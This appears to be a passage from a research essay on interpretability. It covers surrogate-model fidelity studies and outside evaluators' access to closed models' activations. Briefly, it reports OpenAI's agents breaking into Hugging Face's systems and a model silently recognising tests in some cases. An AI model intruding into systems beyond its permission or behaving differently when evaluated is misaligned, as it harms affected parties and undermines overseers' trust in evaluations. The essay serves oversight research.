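Chlenski and colleagues use these quantities to test how well a surrogate S stands in for a target T. Each score is a squared correlation, r²:

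- Prediction fidelity compares the models' log-odds across prompts, r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T).
- Attribution fidelity compares their attributions across all deletions, r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T).
- Mechanistic fidelity compares what the deletions do inside each model, such as the size of the movement ‖Δz‖ or its angle to v. It can also compare how much attention each sentence receives.

Outsiders can compute the first two for any model that returns log-probabilities. Mechanistic fidelity requires the internals of both models, so outsiders can't compute it for a closed target. They can still check whether the surrogate's internals predict the target's attributions, a property Chlenski and colleagues call cross-level fidelity.

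The use of r² is based on a simple idea of transfer, in which a matrix A converts the surrogate's states into the target's (z_T = A z_S) and matches their answer directions (Aᵀv_T = c v_S for some number c). Then z_T·v_T = c(z_S·v_S), so the two models' log-odds are proportional and r² is 1. A low r² rules out a good match of this kind, though the models could still be similar in a looser sense.

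### Eleven models on true-or-false questions

The main test used 27,516 sentence-level deletions and 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The eleven models were four from Qwen 2.5, four Llamas, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Only the last three have unpublished weights, but the team also counted the three largest Llamas as closed because it reached them only through an API. The table shows median scores.

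| Measure | Between open models | Open surrogate, closed target | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.650 | 0.669 | 0.718 |
| Attribution fidelity | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.451 |
| Agreement on average attention | 0.904 | – | – |
| Agreement on size of movement | 0.843 | – | – |
| Agreement on angle to v | 0.201 | – | – |
| One model's attention predicting another's attributions | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

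Across all pairs, the models agreed fairly well on the answers (0.72) and less well on which sentences the answers depended on (0.45). For comparison, the attribution score was 0.175 when the team shuffled the attributions and at least 0.913 when it repeated the measurements. Scores for individual pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.83, with the highest for two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

Open surrogate models matched the closed targets about as well as they matched each other. This is mildly encouraging, but half of the targets counted as closed are Llama models with published weights.

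The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 is easy to overinterpret. If two models give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, their scores form two clusters, and the overall correlation is high even if the models' confidence is unrelated within each cluster. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 overall but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two classes. Across all pairs, median fidelity was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions on questions whose answer is "true", and 0.41 and 0.43 on questions whose answer is "false". On questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was much higher than prediction fidelity.

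Pooling the two classes therefore partly accounts for the main finding, that models often give the same answer for different reasons. The low attribution score is more robust. It is about 0.43 within each class, so one model's attributions explain less than half of the variation in another's.

When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17 while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.72. Predictions also agreed better than attributions in most comparisons on three other benchmarks, which covered logical inference, pronouns and reading comprehension.

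### Similar attention, different effects

Similar attention patterns appear to be weak evidence that two models work in the same way. Attention from the answer position to each sentence, averaged over all heads and layers, agreed closely across the five open models (0.904). But one model's attention explained only about 0.5% of the variation in another's attributions.

Attention measures how much a head reads from a token, not what information the head copies or whether later layers use that information to choose the answer. Movements of the internal state are also weak evidence of how a model chooses its answer. The models mostly agreed on how far a deletion moved the state, but much less on how closely that movement aligned with the direction separating "true" from "false".

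Two details of the measurement probably exaggerate the contrast. A sentence's attention is the sum over its tokens, so long sentences tend to score highly in every model, although agreement was still 0.80 for single words. Attention also has no sign, so two sentences that favour opposite answers equally strongly might get the same attention but would have opposite attributions.

Chlenski and colleagues call the result an access–validity inversion because a signal that requires white-box access was less informative about causes than deletions that any API user can make. The comparison favours the deletions, since the test defines a cause as the effect of deleting text. It also covers only a few internal signals and does not include sparse autoencoder latents or activation patching, so the result is a reason for caution about attention, but not a general case against looking inside models.

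### When a surrogate works

Results also varied widely between prompts. The best open surrogate for GPT-4o was Qwen 2.5-14B. On the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% by picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Selecting prompts on which the surrogate was confident did not improve its accuracy.

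All of this concerns classification. Open-ended writing has no fixed pair of answers whose scores can be subtracted, so researchers would need another measure. Deleting a sentence can also leave an odd prompt that models react to in unusual ways. The three models with unpublished weights date from 2024 and 2025, and the Claude and GPT-5 families are missing because they don't provide log-probabilities. The method therefore can't test surrogates for some of the closed models that researchers most want to understand.

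The study also did not test open surrogates from the closed model's own developer, such as Gemma for Gemini or gpt-oss for GPT. Such pairs might match better, but being in the same family did not guarantee high fidelity in the pairs that were tested.

A team that has found a refusal latent in an open model could adapt the test by deleting phrases from a request and tracking the log-odds between a first word that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. High attribution fidelity would show that the same phrases lead both models to refuse, but the team would need access to the closed model's activations to show that it has a matching latent.

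### What a developer would have to offer

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed that developers build "research APIs" for outside scientists. They distinguished five kinds of access: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information such as training data. Their recommended core had five features:

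- information about the model's size and training
- logits and a choice of sampling methods
- old versions that stay available
- fine-tuning
- families of related models

Bucknall and Trager's core list does not include reading activations, although the researchers they interviewed agreed that interpretability needs more access than other fields. One said, "you'd need everything". Bucknall and Trager limited it to what seemed feasible in 2023, when their interviewees considered interpretability tools too immature for the largest models.

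Different comparisons need different amounts of access. Log-probabilities are enough to compare prediction and attribution fidelity. Comparing refusal directions requires reading activations at a chosen site, and testing what those directions do requires changing activations during a run. Training a dictionary requires either millions of activations or permission to run the training on the developer's servers. None of these comparisons requires a copy of the weights.

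The terms for describing such offers are not yet standardized. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Their AL2 includes log-probabilities and fine-tuning, but only AL3 includes access to activations. A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, adopted the same levels, but its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), places partial access to selected activations at AL2. Two developers could therefore both promise AL2 access when only one of them offers any access to activations.

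The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't clearly entitle outside evaluators to a model's activations, gradients and logits. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code as requiring adequate access for outside evaluators, with these as examples. Apollo Research describes the same examples as applying to in-house evaluators, and the code qualifies them with "as appropriate".

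### What outsiders had received by late 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluators had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Developers were already using such access themselves. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic read the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5% of cases where it did not say so, compared with 0.8% where it did. *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system runs classifiers on activations at every token its models generate, but business customers generally can't see those activations. Reading activations at scale is therefore technically possible, at least inside a company.

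In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and outsiders investigating the incident could see little. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, and its 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability.

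Access widened in the autumn, when METR gained employee-level access at Anthropic and OpenAI made narrower agreements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, describes employee-like access as covering a company's systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's four assessors include the interpretability company Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz. Apollo Research, another of the four, says OpenAI narrowed its four-month pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

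As far as public accounts show, no two developers have offered outsiders the same access to activations. Participation is also largely voluntary. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

Employee-level access at several companies would not by itself make results comparable, because each company's employees use its own tools. Apollo Research asks for parity between a company's internal and external evaluators, including access to any version of the model that the company can steer away from recognising tests. This would let outsiders check each company's claims. But if one company used a probe to detect whether a model recognises tests and another used a dictionary, their outside evaluators would also be using different methods.

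### The case for common access and the case against

Common access would make results from different companies comparable. Without it, if another developer reported that its model silently recognised tests in 2% of cases, nobody could tell whether the model differed from Mythos Preview or the company had used a less sensitive probe. To compare the two models, a regulator would need the same probe design applied at corresponding sites on the same prompts. Common access would also let outsiders repeat a company's analysis, which they can't do when only its staff can read the activations.

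Developers have serious reasons for caution. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of each type of access. They rated reading a model's internals as high risk for theft and accidental exposure, and changing them as the riskiest type of access overall. The ratings are indicative, and they group activations with weights. Much of the risk of theft comes from copying weights, and much of the risk of tampering comes from permanent changes to the model. An interface that returns selected activations and undoes every change after the run should therefore carry less risk than these ratings suggest.

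Other objections apply to activations too. Charnock and colleagues note that even log-probabilities can reveal architectural details, and that hosting evaluators takes up staff time. They also warn that evaluators who work with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. This is especially a problem for comparisons, because anyone comparing two closed models has to learn something about both.

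Some scepticism about the benefits is also reasonable. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting as agents over long tasks. A company might fairly object to taking security risks for methods that may not yet answer the important questions. But outsiders can't find out how well the methods work on the largest closed models without access to those models.

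Technical safeguards could reduce the conflict. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes a standard interface that exposes internal signals without the raw weights, runs on protected hardware and controls what data leaves. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) had earlier suggested neutral hosts and download limits for the same purpose. A neutral host would be especially useful for comparisons, because neither company would have to show its activations to the other.

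### A minimal common record

Two evaluators could report their results in the same format even without a common interface. The table applies the specification for open models to a finding such as "this model has a refusal direction". It adds the model version, dictionary and seed, and lists the objections a developer might raise.

| Item | Difference it would expose | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
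| Model version | An early checkpoint compared with a finished product | Reveals unreleased models and release plans |
| Site | Readings taken before attention in one model and after it in the other | Reveals the layout of a layer |
| Relative depth | An early reading compared with a late one | Can reveal the number of layers |
| Normalisation | Raw vectors compared with rescaled ones | Reveals a design choice |
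| Precision | Effects of rounding, including changes of expert | Reveals how the company cuts its running costs |
| Prompt format | Different templates or token positions | Reveals system prompts and special markers |
| Dictionary | Different widths, L0 values or training text | Reveals training data and the length of activation vectors |
| Seed | Latents that would not reappear after retraining | Little to hide, but a second training run costs money |

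The version matters because companies train and test many checkpoints of one model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Embedded evaluators may see much earlier ones, so a refusal direction missing from one company's model might not have formed yet. A company could give each checkpoint a private identifier and state its stage of training without revealing its release plans. It would also have to keep the checkpoint available, as Bucknall and Trager recommended, or nobody could repeat the test.

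Developers can often make an item less revealing but still useful. A layer's index and its exact relative depth together reveal the total number of layers, since layer 45 at a depth of 0.5625 means the model has 80 layers. Even the depth alone shows that the total is a multiple of 16, because 0.5625 is 9/16. Rounding the depth to the nearest 5% hides this and misplaces the site by at most two layers in an 80-layer model.

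Evaluators could normalise the strength of an intervention by giving it as a share of the typical vector length, so readers don't need the raw scale. If the companies allow it, evaluators could run both models in one agreed number format to avoid disclosing the format a company usually uses. They need to describe the intervention site only by its role, such as the residual stream after a complete layer.

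The prompt format is sensitive for evaluators too. A complete record would contain every token, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need to keep some test questions secret from developers. Otherwise, a developer could train its next model on them. Evaluators could publish a few example prompts, describe the token position they read (for example, the last token before the reply) and leave the full set with a neutral host.

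The dictionary is the hardest item to share, because its latents can reveal what a model learned from private data and the text used to train it may be secret. Training the dictionary on public text would solve the second problem. Evaluators could keep the dictionaries on each company's servers and publish only the width, L0, variance explained and the share of latents that recur when the dictionary is retrained with another seed. Matching individual latents would still require their activations on a shared set of texts.

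Companies could also use a reference atlas of latents from a panel of open models instead of training new dictionaries. Each company could fit the atlas to its own model in-house and publish only how much variance the atlas explains and how strongly each latent contributes.
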